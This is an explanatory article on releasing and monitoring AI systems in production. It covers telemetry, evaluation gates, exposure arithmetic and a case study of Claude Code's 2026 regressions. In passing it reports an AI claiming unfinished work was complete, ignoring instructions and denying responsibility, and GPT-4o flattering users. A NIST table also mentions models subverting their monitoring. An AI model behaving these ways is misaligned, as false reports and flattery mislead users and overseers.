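# Rapid release and monitoring of AI systems in production

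## What changes in a deployed AI system, and how it is watched

Rapid release, or rapid iteration, means changing a live AI service often and in small steps, and correcting each step based on what developers learn from its use. Monitoring means measuring the live service against expectations its developers set in advance. Production is the live service that real users or other systems depend on. A release is any change a developer puts into production, whether to the model, the text that instructs it or the code that serves it.

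Ordinary software often fails visibly, as when a page does not load or a payment returns an error. AI services can fail this way too, but a regression (a change that worsens something that used to work) more often leaves the service running and the answers fluent. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and trade sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) describe these as silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their accuracy, relevance or safety declines. This can happen because the system's behaviour depends on much more than its code.

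### The parts that can change

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a paper on the software development lifecycle, puts this dependence into a formula. Six ingredients together make up the system's configuration:

$$c = (k, d, f, \theta, p, e)$$

Here *k* is the version of the code, *d* is a snapshot of the data, *f* is the rules that turn raw data into model inputs, *θ* is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), *p* is the prompts and the logic that links model calls, and *e* is the environment the system runs in. The behavior users see, *B*(*c*), depends on all six together, so a team that wants to reproduce a past answer needs all of them as they were at the time.

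In an invented example, an online shop sells walking boots and runs a support chatbot on a model it rents from a supplier. The shop gives refunds on full-price boots for 60 days and on sale boots for 30, and it exchanges any pair for another size for up to 90 days. A customer writes that a pair bought on sale 40 days ago pinches, and asks to send it back. The chatbot should answer that the customer can no longer get a refund but can exchange the boots for a larger size.

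If the supplier replaces the model's weights, the chatbot may handle the two deadlines differently even though the shop has edited nothing. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems*, an essay from a company that sells observability tools, lists supplier updates among the ordinary causes of changed answers. Often the supplier alters only the post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's manner and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates of this kind to GPT‑4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. A boot-shop chatbot using such a model might assure the customer that a refund sounds fair.

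Other changes leave the weights alone. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in April 2026 the company instructed its coding assistant to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. On one test in a wider set run later, two models scored 3% lower with that instruction. Under a similar limit, the shop's chatbot gives a correct, brief "no" but doesn't mention the exchange. A reasoning setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the assistant's default from high to medium to shorten long waits, then restored a high default in April after users complained. With less reasoning, the shop's chatbot might never check whether the boots were on sale. The same account describes a third fault,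 in code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The code kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive.

The material the model works from can also change. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and places the best matches in front of the model. If an overnight job re-indexes the shop's files and last year's returns page comes out on top, the chatbot will quote a rule that no longer applies. The chatbot also calls tools, such as a function that looks up orders. If that function starts writing dates in the American order, the chatbot can read 4 May as 5 April.

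The least visible changes are in the software and hardware that run the model. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling code picks one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults from August and September 2025. In one, a rewrite of the sampling code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens then sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. In another, a misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault was in routing, which assigns requests to servers. At first, 0.8% of one model's requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and a routine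 load-balancing change raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic also runs its models on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations, and on one of them a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic had earlier excluded the most probable token from consideration. For the boot shop, any of these faults could mean that a few customers read "60 days" where most read "30".

Answers can also get worse without a new release. Alenezi points out that a configuration that once met its requirements may later fail them because the world has changed. For example, a postal strike can make the chatbot's advice on returning a parcel wrong.

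### Following one request

Monitoring means checking for conditions that someone chose in advance, such as more than 1% of requests failing in a day. Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data why the system behaved as it did, including in ways nobody predicted. Honeycomb distinguishes the two by whether a team must choose its questions before a failure or can form them afterwards. O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability for Models*, a chapter of a handbook on reliable machine learning, treats observability as a property of the software itself, which developers have to build in. A dashboard added later cannot show details that the software never recorded.

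Those details are telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises such data. Its *Observability primer* divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces, and the example of the pinching boots appears in all three.

Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as requests per minute, error rate and average response time. The customer's question adds one to the request count, and its two-second response time is included in the average, but the metrics keep no other details about it. A log is a timestamped message from one component. The order service might log that it looked up order 5518 at 14:02:07 and found it, but the message usually wouldn't include what prompted the lookup.

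A trace records the path of a single request through every service it touches. It consists of spans, each of which records one piece of work, its timing and some descriptive fields. The root span here runs from the customer's message to the reply. Four spans beneath it cover the document search, the first model call, the order lookup and the second model call, which produced the answer. An engineer who opens this trace can see that the search took place and which model ran.

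OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard, specifies what such spans should hold. The fields include the agent's version, the settings that control randomness in sampling, and the number of tokens read and written. They also include the model the software requested and the model that answered, which can differ when a general name stands for a series of dated versions. Recording the conversation text and system instructions is opt-in. Unless the shop has chosen to record them, its trace of a wrong answer shows the model, the duration and the length, but not that the answer promised a refund. Ordinary web metrics would not reveal the error either, because by those measures, as Honeycomb puts it, "a bad answer delivered quickly is a success".

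### From test to rollback

An evaluation is a repeatable test of how a model or system behaves. The boot shop might keep 300 old questions with known right answers and test each new version on them. It could score the answers by fixed rules, by hand, or with a model judge, which is a second language model that grades the first. An evaluation gate blocks the release of any version that scores below a set threshold.

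A version that passes goes to a canary, the first small share of live traffic to receive a release. An A/B test also exposes a limited group, but it is used to compare versions. The team splits users at random between the old version and the new and measures which does better. The team might learn from a canary that order lookups have started to fail, and from an A/B test that customers prefer the shorter answers. The team then widens the release in steps, which is called a staged rollout, and may hold it at one step for a fixed soak period. If something goes wrong, a rollback returns production to an earlier version.

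Large developers follow roughly this order. As of May 2025, OpenAI first ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff then tried the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Next came safety evaluations, which could block a launch. Finally, before rollout, an A/B test with a small number of users measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes an additional step, in which staff run a candidate model on realistic conversation contexts to estimate how often it will misbehave once deployed. Anthropic likewise lists benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and canary groups.

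This sequence works better for a new model than for the many smaller changes made around one. All six faults in Anthropic's two accounts were outside the model's weights, in routing, configuration, sampling code, a default setting, session handling and one addition to a prompt. In the second account, Anthropic committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on every change to its coding assistant's system prompt, which an engineer can edit in a minute.

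### NIST's definition and categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to clarify the vocabulary in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application", and monitoring as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. By these definitions, a 1% canary already counts as deployment, and a team that re-runs its old test questions against the live chatbot is monitoring it. Engineers usually use the term more narrowly, as Naveed and colleagues do when they define monitoring as collecting and analysing runtime data to determine whether a system still operates as expected. The NIST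 definition covers only the system and the components it directly interacts with, so it excludes surveys of adoption or of the wider economy.

Rao and colleagues sort the work into six categories, which they acknowledge overlap.

| Category | What the team measures | Example from the workshops and literature | In the boot shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting when a model has become stale | Share of test questions answered with the current return rules |
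| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Speed on given hardware; downtime | Response times and failed order lookups |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Joint performance of people and AI over time | How often a customer asks for a human after an answer |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Whether a model tries to subvert its monitoring | Messages written to trick the chatbot into a refund |
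| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Tracking breaches of terms of service | Whether answers respect consumer law on faulty goods |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others | Whether customers writing in a second language lose refunds more often |

An outdated returns page would show up in the first row, if anywhere. Most software teams already have monitoring tools for the second row.

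### From DevOps to agents

Continuous delivery means keeping software ready for release at all times by building and testing it automatically. DevOps combined this practice with the daily running of the service, and according to Rao and colleagues, the software field was converging on DevOps by 2008. These methods shortened the time between writing code and releasing it, but Alenezi observes that the pipeline still carried only code.

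Machine learning broke that arrangement, because a team could now change the product without touching its code, by retraining on new data. Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, therefore put data and models under version control alongside the code and added automated retraining and checks for drift, the gradual divergence of live data from the training data. Adoption has been uneven. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework based on workshops with companies and public agencies, uses a Microsoft scale that runs from level 0, manual work with no tracking of model performance, to level 4, where retraining and release are automatic. It criticizes most MLOps frameworks for stopping once a model is deployed and technically monitored. It also covers the application and its use, because it argues that a team can confirm a system's value only in real operation.

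Generative models changed what developers adjust from day to day. Alenezi notes that in LLMOps, the newest branch (for large language models), developers often revise a prompt, a document collection or the plan an agent follows. The boot shop's documents may change daily, its prompt weekly and its model a few times a year.

Generative systems also gave teams more to measure. When a system uses retrieval, a bad answer may come from a poor search or from the model misreading good search results, so Naveed and colleagues want the two assessed separately. An agent, a model that plans and carries out steps with tools, is harder still to assess because its final response may not show loops, needless tool calls or an unsafe action that led to a correct result. For example, the shop's chatbot could give a customer the right answer after opening three other people's orders.

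### Two views of release speed

Few people in the field think that tests before release can settle how such a system will behave. They disagree about what follows.

One view is that use is the best test of an AI system, so a developer should release early and correct faults as they appear. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this principle iterative deployment. The company at first withheld its GPT‑2 model over fears of malicious use, when it expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and hopes to learn from each how to make the next one safe, so it holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Honeycomb makes a similar argument about engineering. Nobody can fully test a non-deterministic system before release, so a product improves as fast as its team learns from production. The two Anthropic episodes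 lend this view some support, since in both, user complaints led engineers to faults that internal tests had missed.

The other view is that a team should not release faster than it can observe. A participant in the NIST workshops said that suppliers release rapidly, so an organisation buying from them must make sure it can monitor each new feature before adopting it. Rao and colleagues list pace among the barriers to monitoring for this reason. Anthropic's episodes also support this view, since complaints arrived well before engineers could distinguish them from routine ones or link them to a particular change. Honeycomb's premise gives less support to speed than it first appears to, because if learning sets the pace of improvement, releasing faster than a team can learn mostly adds risk.

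How serious a fault is therefore depends largely on how soon someone who can act on it notices, and on whether anyone can undo the harm done in the meantime. A wrong answer about boots costs the shop a refund. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about medicines for the same number of days, rollback will correct later answers but won't help the people who already followed the wrong advice.

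## How release speed and detection delay determine exposure

Exposure is the number of interactions a fault affects before the developer removes it. It depends on how busy the service is, what share of its requests the fault touches, and how long the fault stays live:

$$E = N \times s \times (T + F)$$

*N* is the number of requests per day, and *s* is the share of them affected by the fault. *T* is the detection delay, the time from the faulty release until the developer notices a problem. *F* is the time from detection until the fault is gone, including the search for its cause.

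If a service handles 10 million requests a day and a fault affects 0.8% of them, the fault affects 80,000 requests a day. If the developer needs 14 days to notice it and 2 more to fix it, the exposure is 80,000 × 16, or 1.28 million requests. The inputs here and in the calculations below are illustrative, although 0.8% is also the share of one model's traffic that Anthropic's 2025 routing bug first misdirected.

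Halving the detection delay to 7 days would cut the exposure to 720,000 requests, while halving the repair time to 1 day would cut it only to 1.2 million. A team in this position would therefore reduce exposure much more by detecting the problem earlier than by rolling back faster.

The formula estimates the number of affected requests, not the amount of harm, and assumes that the affected share of traffic stays constant. If the developer gradually sends more traffic to the release, that share changes, and exposure is the sum of each day's affected requests. The count can also be too low for agents, because one bad step early in a task may spoil the steps that follow.

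Release speed matters once there is more than one fault to consider. If a team makes two releases a day and one in 50 is faulty, it introduces about 15 faults a year. If each fault affects 1.28 million requests, the yearly total is nearly 19 million. Doubling the release rate doubles that total unless each release becomes half as risky, which is plausible if the team is only dividing the same work into smaller releases. Frequent releases can also shorten *F*, because a fix does not have to wait for next month's version, but they make it harder to work out what needs fixing.

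### Releases under suspicion

When a team notices a fault, any release that went live during the detection delay could have caused it. The average number of these releases follows from Little's law, a queueing theory result that John Little proved in 1961. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 30 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays 20 minutes, the shop holds 10 customers on average.

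A release is a possible cause of a newly detected fault until it has been live long enough that a fault in it would have shown. With two releases a day and a detection delay of 14 days, there are 28 possible causes. The fault may also come from two changes that are harmless separately but faulty together, and 28 releases form 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 pairs. A team that releases once a week with the same delay has only two releases and one pair to consider. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of releases, so doubling either the release rate or the delay in the first example gives 56 releases and 1,540 pairs.

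Real products come close to these rates. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, its coding assistant, lists 38 versions between 4 March and 18 April 2026, or about 0.8 a day. The pace appears to have risen since then. For the two working weeks from 31 August to 11 September, Anthropic (2026) gives version numbers from 2.1.251 to 2.1.269.

Counting versions understates how much a system changes, because one version can contain many changes. The 10 April version has more than 40 entries in the log. Settings and experiments that run on the developer's servers may not appear as versions.

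### Why small faults are slow to see

A team cannot simply decide to detect faults sooner, because the delay depends partly on how small the fault is. To find out whether a new version does worse than the old one, the team grades a sample of answers from each and compares the pass rates. These will differ a little by chance even if the versions are equally good. A standard approximation gives the sample needed to tell a real drop from chance:

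$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here *p* is the usual pass rate, *d* is the drop the team wants to detect, and *n* is the number of graded answers needed from each version. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first means that 5% of comparisons between equally good versions produce a false alarm, and the second means that the test detects a real drop of size *d* four times in five. To meet both conditions, *d* must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The difference combines two samples, so the constant is 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

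Detecting a 3-point drop from an 80% pass rate takes about 2,800 graded answers per version (16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03²). With only 300 per version, the test would detect that drop about 15% of the time. If the boot shop's chatbot has 200 conversations a day, staff would have to grade every one for two weeks to get enough from the new version.

A severe fault can be even harder to detect if it affects few people. If the pass rate falls by 20 points on 0.8% of traffic, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.16 points, and the required sample rises to a million answers per version. The table below is for a hypothetical service that receives 10 million requests a day, grades 500 answers per version per day, and has no other way of noticing a fault.

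| Drop in pass rate | Traffic affected | Graded answers per version | Days of grading | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | All | 256 | 0.5 | 0.5 million |
| 3 points | All | 2,844 | 6 | 1.7 million |
| 1 point | All | 25,600 | 51 | 5.1 million |
| 20 points | 0.8% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 32 million |

The total in the last column grows as the overall drop shrinks. A drop half as large causes half as many extra wrong answers per day but takes four times as long to detect, so the total doubles. In practice users would complain long before day 2,000, but the table shows why the faults that look mildest may cause the most extra wrong answers when a team relies on an overall average.

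The team needs a much smaller sample if it knows which traffic is affected. Within the affected 0.8%, the drop is the full 20 points, and 64 graded answers per version are enough. But nobody knows in advance which 0.8% to check. A team could divide its traffic into 100 groups by language, server or session length and test each one, but at the 5% significance level it should expect about five false alarms per round. A stricter threshold would remove most of those but require larger samples.

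Rare faults need a different calculation because most samples contain none. If a team checks *n* answers and finds no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit, known as the rule of three, is the rate at which *n* answers would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. After 1,000 clean answers, the rate could still be 0.3%, which is 30,000 requests a day on the example service. To show that a fault occurs no more than once in 100,000 requests, the team needs 300,000 clean answers, and that rate would still mean 100 cases a day.

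Both calculations assume that the graded answers are independent and resemble real use. A team learns less from ten answers in one long conversation than from ten answers to ten different customers.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began to report that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the reports to three changes in the product. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API, through which other developers call the models directly.

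Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. By Anthropic's account, staff saw this loss in the tests and judged it an acceptable tradeoff, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts it among the problems that internal tests failed to catch. The company explained the change within the product and listed it in the changelog.

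Users soon complained that the assistant felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a selector in the interface, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days, though some users may have waited longer. The changelog entry for that day covers business customers and people who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. Anthropic's notes for 20–24 April list the same switch from medium to high for subscribers to Pro and Max, the individual plans. Going by those dates, Max subscribers had the lower default for nearly seven weeks.

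Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. With every request, Claude Code normally sends the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy so that the next request costs less, but deletes it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns to an old session therefore has to pay for the whole history again. In an extreme case that InfoQ relays from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, a session holding 900,000 tokens sits idle for an hour and the next message uses up a significant part of the user's allowance. The bug was in code meant to reduce this cost by clearing old reasoning once after an idle hour.

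Because the clearing continued on every later turn, the API kept only the latest block of reasoning. The assistant went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. If the user sent a message while the assistant was using a tool, it lost the reasoning from the current turn too. The repeated deletions also meant that the cache no longer matched the conversation, so each request took more computation. Anthropic believes this caused separate, seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

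The faulty code passed several reviews by people and automated tools, along with unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. The bug needed an hour of inactivity, so a test that starts a fresh session could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder for engineers to reproduce. One involved message queueing and ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release. The changelog lists 13 versions in that period.

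Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6.

The length limit went live on 16 April together with Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The new instruction capped final responses at 100 words and text between tool calls at 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. A user who got worse code on the day of release could not tell whether the model or the prompt had caused it.

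Staff found the cause by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and measuring what changed. They ran a broader set of evaluations than before, and one revealed the 3% drop from the length limit. The drop affected the older Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7, so the new model could not have caused it. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it.

The effort setting and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and each affected a different slice of traffic. Users could therefore report different symptoms on the same day, and together the problems looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback.

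The three changes stayed live for different reasons. Complaints about the effort setting came quickly, but Anthropic spent most of the 34 days it was live deciding whether they justified a reversal. The caching bug lasted because engineers could not reproduce it. The length limit was live only briefly, partly because an investigation was already under way. Anthropic published no traffic figures for any of the changes, so outsiders cannot calculate the exposure.

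### What users could work out from outside

Until Anthropic published its findings, users had to choose among several explanations. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a week earlier that many suspected the company of weakening the model to save computing power. Anthropic, which had already fixed the caching bug, denied this and referred Axios to Cherny's 6 March post about the effort setting. Axios also raised the possibility that people had grown used to a tool that once impressed them and started noticing its flaws.

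Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic at first implied in its replies that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame.

The most detailed outside evidence came from session logs. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she complained on GitHub that Claude got worse in February, and that it ignored instructions or claimed unfinished work was complete.

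In the logs, the assistant read 6.6 files for every file it edited between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7% of all edits, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. A script that detected when the assistant stopped early or denied responsibility for a problem triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and had never triggered before.

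These figures are good evidence that the user's experience got worse, but weaker evidence about the cause. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The model's median reasoning length, which benvanik estimated from a related field in the logs, fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and changed little after 4 March. Anthropic had also introduced a new model, Opus 4.6, in February.

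The user's work also changed, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to sometimes ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The script's author wrote it in response to the trouble, so the zero before 8 March may only mean that nobody was counting. The reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ finds, but the dates fit much less well.

Adaptive thinking, a feature in which the model sets how much it reasons on each turn, may have been a fourth cause. Cherny said he suspected it in a reply on Hacker News, after reading five transcripts from one user and confirming that the effort setting was high throughout. On the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. Only telemetry on individual requests could have distinguished this cause from the change in the default.

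Other outside measurements were less careful. In April the team behind BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy on their hallucination test had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. Scores on the six tasks common to both runs had barely changed.

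Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. By the sample-size formula, detecting a one-point difference at that level takes about 40,000 tasks per model, so unless the tests were very large, the result is weak evidence of a decline. She also reports that a security firm's chief executive told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and completed tasks, but she does not explain how the team calculated that figure.

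Users' complaints correctly showed that something had gone wrong, but they were a poor guide to the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that infrastructure bugs had also caused earlier complaints about Claude, and that faults users blame on the model are often in the software around it.

### Keeping attribution possible

Attribution means establishing which change caused a fault. The easiest way to start is often to rule out parts of the system. For example, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the product built on top of it. After that, finding the cause depends on records and comparisons that the team set up before anything went wrong.

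Anthropic's engineers had internal records, but customers who build on a product also need to attribute faults, and for that they need at least a dated list of changes. Claude Code's public changelog was detailed, but it included only one of the three changes, the one to the effort setting. The entries for 26 March do not mention clearing old reasoning, those for 16 April do not mention the length limit, and the long list for 10 April omits the fix for the caching bug. A user comparing a bad week with the changelog would have found the effort change and perhaps blamed it for everything.

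The log has since become more useful for this purpose. The entry for 4 November 2026 includes a notice that Claude Code may now drop a model's earlier reasoning when a user resumes a conversation begun in an older version. A change of this kind went unlisted in March. Two days after the November entry, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that stops the program from fetching feature flags, which are switches that a developer can change remotely without releasing a new version. The flags then keep their built-in defaults, so a user who stays on one version avoids unannounced changes made through them, though the model and the servers can still change.

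A more direct test is to keep a small random group of users, say 1%, on an older configuration for several weeks. If answers get worse for everyone else but not for this group, a release is responsible. If both groups get worse, the cause is something they share, such as a server fault or a change in what people ask. Habituation would also affect both groups. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 1% is 100,000, more than enough to sample from.

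The comparison measures the combined effect of all releases since the split, so an improvement in one can hide a fault in another. The held-back users miss improvements, and the team cannot fairly withhold security fixes from them. The team should assign users, not individual requests, to each group, because a fault like the caching bug builds up over a whole session.

Once a comparison has shown that some release is at fault, the team can search for it by halving. It rebuilds the configuration from the middle of the period, tests it, and keeps whichever half must contain the fault. Five rounds reduce 28 suspect releases to one. This works only if the team can restore old prompts, settings and data as well as old code, which is why Alenezi's formula includes all six ingredients in the version. The search also needs larger samples than detection does. If each test has 80% power and the tested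 version contains the fault in all five rounds, the chance of getting every round right is only 33%.

Ablation can be done without an old version to compare against. For a 28-line prompt, it takes 29 test runs: one with the full prompt and one with each line removed. Each comparison can need fairly few tasks, because both versions are tested on the same ones and differences in difficulty cancel out. If only one task in ten changes its result between versions, about 870 tasks are enough to detect a 3-point drop, compared with 2,800 per version if each is tested on different tasks.

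Removing one line at a time can miss an effect that several lines produce together. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, deleting only one may change nothing. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, and InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after 20 April. Testing every pair of 28 lines would take another 378 runs, so teams usually have to guess which pairs to test.

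The remaining option is to release less often. If problems take 14 days to detect, a team that wants only one release to investigate at a time must wait 14 days between releases. That allows 26 releases a year, compared with 730 at two a day. Few teams would accept that, and urgent fixes cannot wait. Combining 28 changes into one fortnightly release doesn't help either, because the team would still have to work out which of the 28 caused a problem.

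A more realistic policy is to release separately only the changes that could affect answer quality. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a week before the length limit, users and staff could have judged the model without the new instruction. The company now plans extra precautions for any change that could trade off against intelligence, while other fixes can go out as before. This works only if staff identify those changes correctly, and the developers who introduced the caching bug regarded their change as an efficiency improvement.

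## Why developers release quickly, and what speed is known to cost

A team that releases once a fortnight can trace its faults more easily, but its users wait longer for every correction. Suppose a fault affects 80,000 requests a day and the fix is ready at a random point in the fortnight. Its release will be delayed by a week on average, during which another 560,000 requests will go wrong. Improvements are delayed too, so users get worse answers until the next release.

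Small releases are also easier to recover from when they fail. Suppose a team has 20 changes ready, each with a 2% chance of containing a fault. If it releases them together, the chance of at least one fault is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a rollback withdraws the good changes along with the bad one. If it releases them separately, it should expect the same number of faults, but each rollback withdraws only one change, and the engineer who wrote it probably still remembers how it works. A reviewer can also read 50 changed lines more carefully than 1,000. These advantages shrink when faults take weeks to notice, because any of many small releases could then be the cause.

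Some failures appear only in real use. The boot shop's 300 test questions come from past customers, so they cannot include a question about a promotion that starts next week. Claude Code's caching bug could not appear in a fresh test session. Running the same tests for another month would probably have found neither problem.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has argued for learning from release since 2019, when it published its GPT‑2 language model in successively larger sizes. Six months after the first release, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version, with 1,558 million parameters, a few months later, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

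In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from early 2023, OpenAI extended this reasoning to all the systems leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that developers cannot plan safety entirely in advance because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", in which developers release less powerful systems first and learn from them while the stakes are fairly low, to avoid having only one chance to get a powerful system right. Gradual release would also give the public and lawmakers time to adapt.

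OpenAI gave the practical side of the argument in *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023). It wrote that, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. The document's figures also support releasing quickly, although OpenAI did not use them that way. The company spent more than six months making GPT‑4 safer after training ended. By its own measures, the finished model was 40% more likely than GPT‑3.5 to produce factual content and 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. People kept using the less accurate model during those months. Some of the improvement presumably came from the extra work, so the loss from waiting was smaller than the figures suggest.

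OpenAI has since described safety as a science that needs contact with the real world and listed more cautious forms of release for riskier systems, such as limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) bases the newest version of the argument on a case in which limited internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. Staff paused access until they had built better tests and safeguards.

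That case is good evidence that tests alone are not enough, but much weaker evidence for releasing quickly, because the users were few, the company was monitoring them, and access stopped when problems appeared. Developers must expose some users to a system to learn from its use, but they do not need millions of users or another release the next day. The argument also holds only if the harm at each step is small enough to accept. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

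According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history and argued that it now favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2019 follow-up gives his first complaint some support. OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT‑2 to a belief that advanced AI would arrive in one jump, but at the time it was already releasing the model in steps and was prepared to stop.

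His second complaint is about the burden of proof. Releasing by default and stopping only on clear evidence of harm works tolerably for faults that show up at once. It works badly for faults that take weeks to distinguish from ordinary complaints, because many people may encounter them before the evidence is clear.

### What surveys of software teams show

DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, is a Google Cloud research program that surveys people who build software. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who worked on the research behind the program, recalls that releases used to involve hundreds of error-prone manual steps and caused so much disruption that companies dared to make them only once a year. The 2013 survey suggested that releasing several times a day was reasonable, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, far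 more frequent releases. By 2015 Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day.

For years, speed and stability appeared to rise together. Kim attributes this to automated tests and releases, good telemetry, a culture of learning, and software divided so that one team could release its part without waiting for others. These practices plausibly improve both, so a team that releases more often without adopting them has no reason to expect the same result.

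The pattern changed as developers began writing code with AI. *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page, reports DORA's 2024 estimate that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the rate at which changes reach production. Documentation quality rose by 7.5% and perceived code quality by 3.4%. The 7.2% is an estimated change in a survey measure, so it does not mean that seven more releases in every hundred failed. The page quotes Laura Tacho, who says AI raises risk because developers put more code into each change. If she is right, AI had undone one of the main advantages of frequent release, which is that each change is small.

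For the 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people between 13 June and 21 July. This time, throughput rose with AI use, but so did instability. Harvey (2025), who leads the program, writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput "but often at the cost of stability". He told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

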